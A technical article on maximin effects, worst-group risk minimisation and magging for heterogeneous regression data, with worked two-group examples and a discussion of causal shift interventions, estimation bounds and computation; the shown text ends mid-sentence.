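# Maximin effects and worst-environment risk minimisation in heterogeneous data

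## Environments, risk and what a worst-case guarantee covers

Maximin effects and worst-environment risk minimisation are approaches to regression for data from several sources, such as different hospitals, years or laboratory conditions. Statisticians developed them for problems in which the relation between predictors and outcome changes from one source to the next. The aim is a model that still predicts acceptably in the source where it does worst, whereas ordinary regression aims for the best average prediction over all the data.

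An environment, also called a group, is a condition under which data are collected, with its own joint distribution of the predictors X and the outcome Y. The letter e indexes environments. Environments can be ten different countries or consecutive blocks of an economic time series, two examples from the review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020). The review also distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set in which the model may later be used, such as all other countries or all future states of the economy.

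Training a model on data from a different environment does not always make its predictions worse. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports the AUC of models trained on one hospital's patients and applied to another's. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For patients of hospital 73, training on data from hospital 199 instead of their own raised AUC by 0.06. For patients of hospital 338, the same change lowered it by 0.04, and losses were more common than gains.

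### Pooled least squares in two groups

A linear predictor forecasts Y as βᵀX, a weighted sum of the predictors with coefficient vector β. Its risk in environment e is the expected squared error there:

R_e(β) = E_e[(Y − βᵀX)²].

Pooled least squares combines all the data and picks the β with the smallest average squared error, so each environment counts in proportion to its share of the observations.

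Two groups are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose both groups have the same two predictors, each with mean zero and variance one, and uncorrelated with each other. The Gram matrix E[XXᵀ], which collects the expected products of the predictors, is then the identity in both groups. The true coefficients are (1, 2) in the first group and (1, −1) in the second, so the first predictor has the same effect in both groups, while the effect of the second changes sign. Three quarters of the data come from the first group.

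Because the Gram matrix is the same in both groups, the pooled coefficients are the weighted average of the two vectors, (1, ¾ · 2 − ¼ · 1) = (1, 1.25). With an identity Gram matrix, the risk of any β in a group is the squared distance between β and that group's own coefficients, plus the noise variance. For the pooled model, the distance term is 0.75² ≈ 0.56 in the first group and 2.25² ≈ 5.06 in the second. Always predicting zero gives a distance term of 5 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the pooled model does worse than this in the second group, which is the minority.

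Collecting more data does not help, because the pooled estimate only gets closer to (1, 1.25), which is wrong for both groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) show the same problem in financial data in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, the paper that introduced maximin effects. They forecast the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of twelve futures prices, which gives 60 predictors. They trained on two thirds of a ten-year record, more than half a million observations, which is far more than textbook standards require for 60 coefficients. The least squares fit did well mainly at the start of the training period, then declined, and did much worse on the later data. They also divided the record, rather arbitrarily, into three equal blocks of time and computed a maximin fit, which performed about as well on the later data as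 on the training data.

### Three scores for a worst case

"Worst" needs a scale, and the literature uses three. The plainest is the risk itself, and the worst-environment risk is the largest R_e(β) over the observed environments. Explained variance measures how far β improves on always predicting zero:

V_e(β) = E_e[Y²] − R_e(β).

Some papers call it reward. In the example it equals 2βᵀb_e − βᵀβ, where b_e holds the coefficients of environment e, and the noise drops out. Regret is R_e(β) minus the lowest risk that any allowed predictor reaches in environment e. If every linear predictor is allowed, regret in the example is just the distance term.

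For the pooled coefficients, and with a noise variance of 1 in both groups, the scores are as follows.

| Group | Own coefficients | Risk | Explained variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (¾ of the data) | (1, 2) | 1.56 | 4.44 | 0.56 |
| Second (¼ of the data) | (1, −1) | 6.06 | −3.06 | 5.06 |

The second group is the worst case by all three scores, but the scores can differ on which group is worst. If the noise variance in the first group is raised to 10, its risk rises to 10.56 while its explained variance and regret stay the same. The first group is then the worst case by risk, although no choice of coefficients could bring its risk below 10. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the noisiest environment can dominate the worst-case squared error. It adds that the predictor with the smallest worst-case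 regret does not depend on the noise levels, provided the allowed predictors include the true regression function of every environment.

The scores also lead to different predictors. The maximin effect, the coefficient vector that maximises the smallest explained variance across environments, is (1, 0) in the example. Minimising the largest regret gives (1, 0.5) instead.

The rule behind all of these comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, he set out a single framework for estimation and hypothesis testing in 1939, and with it the principle of minimising the maximum risk. The statistician has to choose a decision without knowing which of several distributions is the true one, and the loss depends on both the decision and the true distribution. A minimax decision makes the largest expected loss over all the candidate distributions as small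 as possible. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under rather weak conditions that such decisions exist. He drew on the theory of two-person zero-sum games, with the statistician as one player and an imagined opponent who picks the distribution. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define their maximin effects by explicit analogy with this theory, with an opponent who picks the regression coefficients.

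MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* mentions another result from 1939, that under certain regularity conditions a minimax rule has the same risk whichever distribution is true. Similarly, in the two-group example, the maximin effect (1, 0) explains a variance of exactly 1 in each group. That is much less than the 4.44 that the pooled fit explains in the larger group, a loss accepted so that the explained variance never falls below 1.

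### The uncertainty set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the test distributions in some collection 𝒫, called the uncertainty set. The general problem is to find the β that minimises the largest E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²] over all P in 𝒫. Methods differ mainly in which distributions they include in 𝒫.

One approach guards against every distribution within a ball of fixed radius around the training distribution. The ball limits the size of a shift without modelling how the shift arises, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. A ball large enough to include the shifts that matter may also include many that the process behind the data could never produce. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) argue in *Causality-oriented robustness* that protecting against all of them makes predictions too cautious, especially with many predictors.

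Data from several environments suggest a smaller set, the convex hull of the observed distributions, which contains all their mixtures. A mixture arises when the test data contain the same groups in unknown proportions. The risk in a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in its components and cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst case is always one of the observed environments. Protecting against every mixture is therefore no harder than protecting against those environments. The same argument works for explained variance. Regret is not a plain average, because the best predictor changes with the mixture, but it is a convex function of the mixing weights and so also peaks at a single environment. Freni and colleagues proved this for regret.

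If the predictors have the same distribution in every environment, the guarantee also covers new environments whose regression function is a weighted average of the observed ones. For plain risk, the noise must also be equal across environments. In the example, the guarantee covers any group with coefficients (1, c) where c is between −1 and 2, but no group outside that range. The predictor (1, 0.5) has a regret of 2.25 in each observed group, but its regret would be 12.25 in a new group with coefficients (1, 4).

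### Structural equations and shift interventions

To say anything about environments outside the convex hull, one needs an account of how environments come to differ. Structural equation models provide one. They state how each variable arises from its direct causes plus noise, and unlike ordinary equations they have a direction: the left-hand side responds to the right-hand side and not the reverse. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a chain of three variables, X1 → Y → X2:

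- X1 = ε1
- Y = X1 + εY
- X2 = Y + ε2

For example, X1 could be exposure to a hazard, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and X2 a blood marker that the disease raises. The noise terms are independent, with variance 10 for ε1 and εY and variance 1 for ε2.

The causal parameter consists of the coefficients of the direct causes of Y in the equation for Y, with zeros for all other predictors. In this model it is (1, 0), because X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. Least squares gives (1/11, 10/11), with most of the weight on the marker X2, because X2 is Y plus a little noise and so predicts Y much better than X1 does. The least-squares risk is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal parameter.

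Now suppose that the laboratory changes its test kit and every marker reading goes up by 10. This is a shift intervention: an outside change that adds a fixed or random amount A to some variables and leaves the equations otherwise as they were. The third equation becomes X2 = Y + ε2 + A. Nobody's disease has changed. Substituting the equations into the prediction error of an arbitrary β gives

Y − β1X1 − β2X2 = (1 − β1 − β2)X1 + (1 − β2)εY − β2ε2 − β2A.

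The shift enters only through the last term, with weight β2. For the least squares predictor, A = 10 adds (10/11)² · 100 = 82.6 to the risk, raising it from 0.91 to about 84. For the causal parameter, β2 is zero and the risk remains 10. The least squares risk grows without bound as the shift increases.

*Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022) states this for linear models in general, with shifts that may act on any predictor but not directly on Y. Under the causal parameter, the residual is the noise of Y whatever the shift, so the risk is constant. For every other coefficient vector, some sequence of shifts drives the risk to infinity. The causal parameter is therefore the minimax solution when 𝒫 contains shifts of every kind and size.

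But few applications face shifts of every size. In the chain, the least squares predictor has a lower risk than the causal parameter as long as the shift in X2 is smaller than √11, or about 3.3. If we knew the shift would never exceed 3, the best choice would be a third predictor, (0.5, 0.5), whose risk is at most 5. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, make the same observation about bounded interventions in linear models, and Shen and colleagues call the causal predictor conservative for this reason.

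The invariance also depends on having measured the right variables. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that if some causes of Y are unmeasured, and their distribution given the measured causes differs between environments, then the regression of Y on the measured causes can differ too.

### Mixtures, new interventions and causes

The chain also shows that a guarantee over mixtures need not extend to new interventions. Following Arjovsky and colleagues, we can add a second training environment in which ε1 and εY have variance 20 instead of 10. This environment is harder for every linear predictor, so minimising the larger of the two risks means fitting it alone. The resulting coefficients are (1/21, 20/21), which put even more weight on the marker than before. The predictor's risk is at most 0.95 in both environments and in any mixture of them. This guarantee does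 not cover the new test kit, which raises the risk to about 92. Neither training environment contained a shift in X2, and reweighting the two cannot produce one.

A guarantee over new, stronger interventions is more ambitious, and it needs a model of how shifts enter the system and evidence in the training data of the directions they take. Causal regularisation, for example, covers shifts up to γ times as strong as the observed one, measured by their second moments. Someone who expects only the known hospitals in different proportions doesn't need these extra assumptions and would lose accuracy without gaining protection they need.

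Neither kind of guarantee means that the coefficients are causal effects. The predictor (0.5, 0.5) protects best against shifts of up to 3 in the marker, but it gives half its weight to the marker, which has no influence on Y. A predictor that is stable under unlimited interventions can still have non-causal coefficients if those interventions affect only some of the variables. Suppose that only X1 shifts, by any amount. The coefficients of the least squares predictor (1/11, 10/11) sum to one, so X1 cancels out of the prediction error and the risk stays at 0.91 however far X1 moves. This predictor is far more accurate than the causal parameter, but a doctor who read its coefficients as effects would try to treat the disease by lowering the marker. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) likewise says that stable prediction can use relationships that are not causal,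 but that choosing which interventions to carry out requires a causal model.

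## Maximin effects: definition, geometry and estimation

The maximin effect is meant for the observed groups and their mixtures, and needs no causal model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define it for a regression in which the coefficients themselves are random:

Y_i = B_iᵀX_i + ε_i.

Each observation i has its own coefficient vector B_i, drawn from an unknown distribution. The predictors follow the same distribution throughout and are independent of B_i, so the data are heterogeneous only in their coefficients. The two-group example is the case where B_i takes one value in each group. B_i could also drift slowly over time, or take one value for most observations and different values for a few outliers.

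Let F be the set of values that B_i can take and Σ the Gram matrix of the predictors. In a group with coefficients b, a predictor β has explained variance

V_b(β) = 2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ.

The maximin effect is the β that makes the smallest V_b(β) over all b in F as large as possible. Since V_b(0) = 0 for every b, the maximin effect never has a negative V_b(β) for any b in F. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also allow a smaller F, which contains B_i only with probability 1 − α. This gives up the guarantee for a small fraction of coefficient values but improves it for the rest.

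### The closest point to the origin

Theorem 1 of the paper reduces this two-sided optimisation to minimising γᵀΣγ over H, the convex hull of F. The minimiser γ is the maximin effect. If Σ is the identity, this is the point of H closest to the origin in Euclidean distance. Otherwise the distance depends on Σ. For predictors with mean zero, γᵀΣγ is the variance of the predictions γᵀX.

The proof is short.

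1. For a fixed β, V_b(β) is linear in b, so its minimum over the hull H equals its minimum over F.
2. A change of coordinates turns Σ into the identity: write Σ = CᵀC and replace β and b by Cβ and Cb. Explained variance becomes 2βᵀb − βᵀβ.
3. Let b* be the point of H closest to the origin and b any other point of H. The whole segment from b* to b lies in H, so a small step from b* towards b cannot lead closer to the origin. Hence b*ᵀ(b − b*) ≥ 0, or b*ᵀb ≥ b*ᵀb*. The predictor b* therefore explains at least 2b*ᵀb* − b*ᵀb* = b*ᵀb* in every group.
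4. No other β guarantees as much. An opponent who picks b from H can always answer with b* itself, and then β explains 2βᵀb* − βᵀβ = b*ᵀb* − ‖β − b*‖², which is less than b*ᵀb* unless β = b*.

In the original coordinates the guaranteed explained variance is b*ᵀΣb*.

In the two-group example, with coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1) and an identity Gram matrix, the hull is the segment of points (1, c) with c between −1 and 2. Its closest point to the origin is (1, 0), the solution given earlier. This point is one third of the first vector plus two thirds of the second, even though three quarters of the data come from the first group, because the definition does not use group sizes.

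Correlation between the predictors can change the maximin effect. If the two predictors had a correlation of 0.5, γᵀΣγ would be 1 + c + c² along the segment. This is smallest at c = −0.5, so the maximin effect would be (1, −0.5) and the guarantee would drop from 1 to 0.75.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate the continuous case with coefficients (1, η), where η is uniform between −4 and 6 and the predictors are independent. The pooled coefficients are (1, 1). The covariance between the pooled predictions and the outcome is 1 + η, which is negative when η is below −1, or over three tenths of its range. The maximin effect is again (1, 0), and its explained variance is 1 for every η.

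They also show that the maximin effect is equivalently the predictor with the largest predictions among those whose predictions never correlate negatively with the part of the signal they miss, whichever b is active. The effect is cautious in the sense that it may explain too little of a signal but doesn't overshoot. The pooled fit (1, 1.25) overshoots in the second group, where it misses the signal by (0, −2.25), and the inner product of this error with the fit's coefficients is −2.81.

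The theorem requires all groups to have the same Gram matrix. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, relaxes this requirement when predictors, but not outcomes, are available from the target population, where the model will be used. Guo computes explained variance under the target population's predictor distribution. The closest-point result then holds with the target population's Gram matrix, and the guarantee covers every mixture of the groups' outcome models.

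### Signs, vanishing effects and added groups

In the example, the coefficient with a stable sign stays nonzero and the one that changes sign becomes zero. This does not hold in general, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that the maximin criterion sets to zero effects that can take opposite signs. With an identity Gram matrix and group coefficients (1, 3) and (3, −1), the point of the hull closest to the origin is (2, 1), so the second coefficient is positive even though its sign differs between the groups. The correlated version of the two-group example is another exception.

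The converse does hold, and Guo uses it for interpretation. If a predictor's coefficient is non-zero with the same sign in every group, its maximin coefficient has that sign too, because it is a weighted average of the group coefficients. For coefficients with mixed signs or values near zero, Guo says only that the maximin coefficient is generally not significant. A maximin coefficient of zero therefore rules out a common sign, but a non-zero one does not show that the groups share a sign.

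The entire maximin effect is zero when the convex hull contains the origin. Every predictor then has zero or negative covariance with the outcome in at least one group, so none can guarantee positive explained variance in all groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero effect as a warning that ordinary regression on the same data would probably mislead.

Adding a group enlarges the hull, so the point closest to the origin either stays where it is or moves closer. It moves only if the current effect explains less in the new group than in the old worst case. A new group with coefficients (10, 20) would move the pooled fit a long way, but it leaves the maximin effect at (1, 0). A new group with coefficients (−1, 0) brings the origin into the hull, and the effect becomes zero. Single coefficients can grow even though the overall length cannot. With a new group at (0, 1), the effect moves from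 (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.2), and the guarantee falls from 1 to 0.2.

### Too cautious, and why zero?

A single group can make the maximin effect zero, however well the others agree. If the predictors are unrelated to the outcome in one group, that group's coefficients are all zero, so the convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors contains the origin and the maximin effect is zero. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to the maximin effect in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*.

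Mo and colleagues also object that the maximin effect does not always shift by the same amount as the groups' coefficients when they all shift together. If one predictor has coefficients 1 and −1 in two groups, the maximin effect is 0. Adding a positive amount δ to both coefficients moves the least-squares coefficient by δ, as one would expect, but the maximin effect stays at 0 until δ exceeds 1 and then equals δ − 1. At δ = 3, the groups have coefficients 4 and 2, and the maximin effect is 2, the smaller of the two. Mo and colleagues see this as shrinkage towards an arbitrary baseline, and doubt that anyone wants it in a problem with few predictors.

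There is some evidence that this caution causes trouble in practice. Lund, Mogensen and Hansen (2018), in *Soft Maximin Aggregation of Heterogeneous Array Data*, analysed 275 recordings of brain activity from 13 ferrets shown a white square on a screen. Some recordings had no visible response to the square. A plain average of the separate fits still showed when the square appeared and disappeared, but a maximin combination of them gave mostly noise on the preprocessed recordings. Lund et al. conclude that the maximin effect can "kill the signal completely". Part of the failure may come from estimation, since each fit had 19,600 coefficients.

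Meinshausen and Bühlmann defended the zero baseline in their original paper because nobody wants a model that does worse than a constant. They also showed that for many other baselines, the solution is the baseline itself. Suppose we measure improvement over some fixed predictor b₀ inside the hull, such as the pooled coefficients. Subtracting b₀ from β and from every group's coefficients gives back the original problem, except that the shifted hull contains the origin. By Theorem 1, the solution is zero in the shifted coordinates, which means keeping b₀. In the two-group example with b₀ = (1, 1.25), no change improves both groups. Raising the second coefficient hurts the second group, lowering it hurts the first, and changing the first coefficient alone hurts both.

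This is a good argument against using a single baseline inside the hull, but it gives no reason to prefer zero to other points outside. It also doesn't count against minimising the largest regret, the alternative that Mo and colleagues prefer. Zero seems easiest to defend when making no prediction is a real option, or when there are many predictors and most of them probably have no effect.

Xiong, Guo and Cai (2023), in *Guided Adversarial Robust Transfer Learning with Source Mixing*, similarly call zero a safe choice in high dimensions but a possibly poor one for, say, a hospital that already has a few labelled patients. They replace zero with an initial model built from those patients and the other hospitals' data. They also shrink the hull, keeping only mixtures that predict the hospital's own outcomes almost as well as its true model would. The solution is the point in this smaller set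 closest to the initial model.

One can also keep zero as the reference point and shrink only the hull. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, let the user restrict the mixing weights, for example to a neighbourhood of a prior guess. They prove that the closest-point result still holds for any convex set of weights, and also for non-linear regression functions. Suppose we are sure in the two-group example that the first group will make up at least half of any future population. The possible coefficients are then (1, c) with c between 0.5 and 2, and the restricted maximin effect is (1, 0.5), which guarantees an explained variance of 1.25 instead of 1. But if the belief is wrong and the future population contains only the second group, this predictor has an explained variance of −0.25, which is worse than predicting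 zero.

### Estimation with known groups

To estimate the effect from data, Meinshausen and Bühlmann replace explained variance by its sample version. For group g, with n_g observations, predictor matrix X_g and outcomes Y_g, this is

V̂_g(β) = (2/n_g) βᵀX_gᵀY_g − (1/n_g) βᵀX_gᵀX_gβ.

The maximin estimator minimises

max_g {−V̂_g(β)} + λ‖β‖_q.

The penalty λ‖β‖_q keeps the coefficients small. With q = 1, the norm is the sum of their absolute values, as in the lasso, and the penalty tends to make many of them exactly zero. With q = 2, the norm is their Euclidean length, which gives a ridge-type penalty. With only one group, the estimator is ordinary penalised least squares. λ can be zero if there are few predictors compared with the observations in the smallest group. Otherwise, the paper suggests holding out some data from every group and choosing the λ that gives the largest minimum explained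 variance across groups on the held-out data.

For the theory they use an equivalent form that limits ‖β‖₁ to at most κ, where κ is no smaller than the largest ‖b_g‖₁ of any group. Suppose there are G groups of n/G observations each, p predictors with values between −1 and 1, and Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the estimator's smallest explained variance falls short of the best possible value by at most

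√(G/n) · [6κ² √(2 log(2p²G/α)) + 4κσ √(2 log(2pG/(α√(2π))))].

The argument starts from the training data, where the estimator's worst-group explained variance is at least as high as that of the true maximin effect. Sample explained variance differs from true explained variance because the sample Gram matrices are not exactly Σ and the noise correlates with the predictors by chance. Both errors are of order 1/√(n/G) within a group. The bound contains logarithms because it must hold for all groups and predictors at once.

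The disadvantage compared with pooling is that the error depends on the size of one group instead of the whole data set. With 100 groups, √(G/n) is ten times 1/√n. However, differences between the groups' coefficients add nothing to this error, but they increase the error of a lasso estimate of the pooled coefficients.

The constants are large, though. With half a million observations, three groups, 60 predictors, κ = σ = 1 and α = 0.05, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.11, about a tenth of the noise variance. If the signals are weak, the total explainable variance could easily be smaller than that. The bound shows how the error grows with G, p and n, but it would rarely be useful for certifying a particular model.

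### Unknown groups and the Pareto condition

Often nobody knows which observations share the same coefficients. If the data have a time order and the coefficients change slowly or rarely, Meinshausen and Bühlmann split them into consecutive blocks of observations and treat these blocks as groups. Without a time order, they draw random subsamples of m observations each, which may overlap.

This works only if some of the constructed groups are pure, meaning that all observations in the group have the same coefficients. Call a set of coefficient vectors essential if it has the same maximin effect as all of F. The Pareto condition requires that, with probability at least 1 − γ, there is an essential set in which each vector is the coefficient vector of a pure group. Under this condition they prove a bound like the one above, with the subsample size m in place of n/G, and also bound the distance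 between the estimate and the maximin effect.

In the two-group example the only essential set contains both vectors, so we need at least one pure group of each kind. Random subsampling will not produce such groups. A subsample of 100 observations contains about 75 from the first group and 25 from the second, and behaves like a group with coefficients near (1, 1.25). If all subsamples look like this, the hull of their coefficients is a small region around the pooled coefficients, so the maximin estimate is close to the pooled one.

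The paper works out two cases in which the condition does hold. One is a record with abrupt changes. Each observation keeps the coefficients of the previous one with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise draws at random from J candidates. If a stretch with constant coefficients is at least twice as long as a block, it must contain a complete block. This leads to the requirement G ≥ 4nδJ/γ on the number of blocks. The record must also be long enough for every candidate to turn up, which needs nδ/J to be at least about log(2J/γ). (The published condition has the reciprocal of this logarithm, apparently a misprint, since the derivation just before it gives the logarithm.)

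Suppose there are a million observations, two candidates, a new draw every 10,000 observations on average, and γ = 0.1. This requires 8,000 blocks of 125 observations each. These blocks are far shorter than the typical stretch between draws, and the error bound depends on the block size of 125 rather than the full million observations.

The other case is contamination. Most observations have coefficients b*, and a fraction ε have something else. A random subsample of size m is free of contamination with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so at least one of G subsamples is clean with probability 1 − γ if

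G ≥ log(1/γ) / |log(1 − (1 − ε)^m)|.

With 5% contamination and γ = 0.05, this takes 38 subsamples of 50 observations but about 85,000 subsamples of 200. Larger subsamples reduce noise but are much less likely to be clean.

One clean subsample is enough to stop outliers from inflating the estimate, apart from sampling error, because adding groups to the hull cannot move its closest point farther from zero. Recovering b* also requires the contaminated observations to have coefficients u with (u − b*)ᵀΣb* ≥ 0, which means that b* explains at least as much variance for them as for the clean data. Otherwise the outliers can shrink the effect, possibly to zero.

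Outliers in the noise are a separate problem, for which Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest replacing the sample explained variance with a robust version. An adversary would then have to corrupt a large enough share of the observations in every group to make the estimate arbitrarily large.

### Computation

The estimator minimises a convex function, so in principle it is easy to compute. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested coordinate descent, the standard method for the lasso, which improves one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed. Lund and colleagues point out that coordinate descent does not always find the solution, because the maximum over groups has kinks.

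The algorithm can fail when the two groups have coefficients (1, 3) and (3, −1). Starting from zero with no penalty, it sets the first coefficient to its best value, 1, and then the second to its best value, 0.5. At (1, 0.5) both groups have an explained variance of 3.75, and the algorithm stops because changing either coefficient alone makes one group worse. Changing both together could reach (2, 1), where the explained variance is 5 in each group.

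Meinshausen and Bühlmann also suggest replacing the minimum with a smooth function, (Σ_g V̂_g^ζ)^(1/ζ). Maximising it amounts to weighted least squares, with a weight for group g proportional to V̂_g^(ζ−1). For ζ below 1, groups with little explained variance get more weight. The procedure starts with equal weights, fits the model, recomputes the weights from the fit and repeats. A few rounds are typically enough, and each takes about as much computation as an ordinary regression.

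This fit is a compromise between the average and the worst case, so it is not quite a maximin fit either. The paper takes the limit as ζ goes to zero, but the function approaches the minimum only as ζ goes to minus infinity. For small positive values, such as the 0.01 that Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose for their exchange-rate data, the procedure nearly maximises the product of the explained variances. In the two-group example this gives about (1, 0.10), which explains 1.38 in the first group and 0.80 in the second, whereas the maximin fit explains 1 in each.

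Lund and colleagues report that the approximation did not work in their own applications. They use a different smooth function,

−(1/ζ) log Σ_g exp(−ζV̂_g),

which does approach the minimum as ζ grows and behaves like the average when ζ is small. On the ferret recordings, with ζ set to 2 and to 100, it recovered a fairly clear response to the stimulus, with some shrinkage. Fitting ten penalty values took about one to two minutes on a laptop. *Magging*, the method that had failed on those recordings, avoids the joint optimisation altogether: *Magging* (2014) combines coefficients fitted separately in each group. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) adds confidence regions to the point estimates.

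For millions of predictors, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose a shortcut. As the penalty λ rises towards the value at which all coefficients become zero, the coefficients shrink, and the quadratic part of the explained variance shrinks faster than the linear part. In the limit only the linear part matters. With groups of equal size and the lasso penalty, the direction of the estimate then solves a linear programme:

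minimise ‖β‖₁ subject to βᵀX_gᵀY_g ≥ 1 for every group g.

A one-dimensional fit then sets the overall scale. For the groups (1, 3) and (3, −1), with each X_gᵀY_g scaled to equal the group's coefficients, the programme returns (0.4, 0.2), which has the same direction as the maximin effect (2, 1). An ordinary lasso at its maximal penalty would typically keep only one predictor.

The data enter only through the vectors X_gᵀY_g, which hold one number per predictor and group. With 4,272,227 predictors and three groups, that is about 13 million numbers, whereas a single Gram matrix would have 18 trillion entries. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard the result as a lower bound on what a carefully tuned penalty could achieve.

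### The exchange-rate and company-report data

In the euro–dollar forecast described earlier, their example with few predictors, they computed the maximin fit by reweighting, without a penalty. To compare it with least squares, they rescaled each model's predictions to the same average size, multiplied them by the actual returns and kept a running total of the products. A total that rises steadily means steady predictive power. By this measure, the maximin fit kept its predictive power on the later data and the least squares fit did not.

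This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one currency pair and one split of the data, and is shown as curves without measures of uncertainty. The only comparison was with a least squares fit that gave ten-year-old data the same weight as recent data, so a model that gave old observations less weight might have done as well. Because ζ was small and positive, the fit was closer to maximising the product of the explained variances than to maximising their minimum.

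The second example has far more predictors than observations. The data are annual reports that thousands of listed US companies filed between 1996 and 2000. The predictors are the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, and the outcome is the volatility of the company's share price in the twelve months after filing, relative to its volatility before. Meinshausen and Bühlmann trained on 3,000 reports and tested on just over 16,000, using between 1,000 and 4,272,227 predictors. They compared lasso and ridge regression on the pooled data with the maximal-penalty maximin estimator.

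There were no natural groups, so they used consecutive blocks, either three or a number G chosen by cross-validation. To choose G, they split the training reports in half 100 times, fitted the estimator on G blocks from one half and recorded its lowest explained variance over five blocks from the other. They picked the G for which this minimum was highest on average. Choosing G this way made little difference compared with using three blocks.

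On random sets of 500 reports, the pooled and maximin versions of the lasso performed similarly on average, but the pooled fits varied more from set to set. The pooled fits also lost more performance between training and test data, especially with ridge regression. With 10,000 features or fewer, the cross-validated lasso selected no predictors, while the maximin estimator still found a weak signal.

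However, random sets of reports are samples from the same mixture rather than separate environments, so the variation in performance between them is little guide to performance in the worst year or industry. In both examples, the measure also ignores the scale of the predictions. Shrinkage towards zero is the main drawback of the maximin effect, and a comparison that first rescales all predictions does not fully capture it.

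For ridge-type estimation, the maximin estimator was more than ten times as fast as the pooled fit when cross-validation chose the number of blocks, and about a thousand times as fast with three fixed blocks. Most of this speedup probably comes from using the maximal penalty rather than from the maximin criterion, because the pooled methods had to search for a good penalty and the maximin estimator did not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that the standard maximin estimator, computed by reweighting without this shortcut, is generally slower than pooled estimation.

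## Combining models fitted separately, and confidence intervals for the result

Magging, short for maximin aggregating, avoids the slow joint fit of the maximin estimator. Bühlmann and Meinshausen set it out in *Magging* as a procedure with two steps:

1. Fit each of the G groups separately, with any regression method, to get coefficient vectors b̂_1, …, b̂_G.
2. Choose non-negative weights w_g that sum to one and make the combined predictions Σ_g w_g b̂_gᵀX as small as possible in mean square over all the data. The estimate is Σ_g w_g b̂_g.

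The second step is a quadratic programme:

minimise wᵀΓ̂w subject to w_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g w_g = 1, with Γ̂_gh = b̂_gᵀΣ̂b̂_h.

Here Σ̂ is the sample Gram matrix of all the data, so Γ̂_gh is the average product of the predictions from the models for groups g and h. The programme has G unknowns regardless of the number of predictors, and solving it takes a few lines of code with a standard solver. The separate regressions can run in parallel on different computers.

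Minimising the size of the combined predictions gives the maximin effect because wᵀΓw is the squared distance from the origin to a point of the convex hull, and by Theorem 1 of Meinshausen and Bühlmann the closest such point is the maximin effect. Magging substitutes estimates for the unknown coefficients and Gram matrix. Informally, an effect that all groups share is unchanged by every weighted average, since the weights sum to one, while effects that differ between groups can cancel.

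With two groups the solution has a formula,

w_1 = (Γ_22 − Γ_12) / (Γ_11 + Γ_22 − 2Γ_12),

cut off at 0 and 1. In the running example, with coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1) and an identity Gram matrix, Γ_11 = 5, Γ_22 = 2 and Γ_12 = −1. The weight of the first group is therefore 3/9 = 1/3, and the combination is (1, 0), as before.

Two older ways of combining fits give different answers. Plain averaging, which bagging uses, gives each of the G groups the weight 1/G. Stacking picks the weights so that the combined fit best predicts the outcomes over all observations. In this example, stacking with non-negative weights that sum to one reproduces the pooled fit.

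| Method | Weights | Coefficients | Explained variance, first group | Explained variance, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1/2, 1/2 | (1, 0.5) | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Stacking | 3/4, 1/4 | (1, 1.25) | 4.44 | −3.06 |
| Magging | 1/3, 2/3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Stacking is also more awkward to compute than magging. It compares predictions with the same outcomes used to fit the group models, so it needs refits that leave observations out. Magging does not need these refits, because the outcomes affect its weights only through the fitted models.

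Bühlmann and Meinshausen illustrate the difference with 50 simulated recordings. Each contains the same two-frequency signal, plus noise and seven other frequencies, which are drawn at random from 100 and have random phases. The plain average of the 50 fits, which here equals the pooled fit, bore little resemblance to the common signal. Magging and the joint maximin estimator both came close to it. The design suits magging well because the common signal is identical in every recording.

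They also bound the error of the magging estimate. Let η_1 be the largest squared prediction error of any group's fit relative to its true coefficients, η_2 the largest error in any entry of a group's sample Gram matrix, and κ an upper bound on the sum of absolute coefficients in each group. For predictors with mean zero, the squared prediction distance between the magging estimate and the maximin effect is at most 6η_1 + 4η_2κ². The bound depends on the worst-estimated group, so one small group can make it loose even if the others are large.

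### When the predictors differ between groups

The link between magging and the maximin effect requires the predictors to have the same Gram matrix in every group. Suppose instead that the two groups are equally large and that the correlation between the predictors is −0.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The correlations cancel in the combined data, whose Gram matrix is still the identity, so magging still returns (1, 0). But these coefficients now give an explained variance of −1 in the first group, which is worse than predicting zero. The coefficients (0.33, 0.07) would give an explained variance of about 0.12 in both groups, but magging could not produce them with any choice of weights because they are not a weighted average of the groups' coefficients, (1, 2) and (1, −1).

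The magging estimate still means something here. It is the maximin effect for a population whose predictors follow the same distribution as the combined data and whose outcomes follow either group's model. That population may be of no interest to anyone, so Guo uses the Gram matrix Σ_Q of the target population instead, which a new hospital, for example, can estimate from its patient records before it has any outcomes. The weights then come from the same programme with

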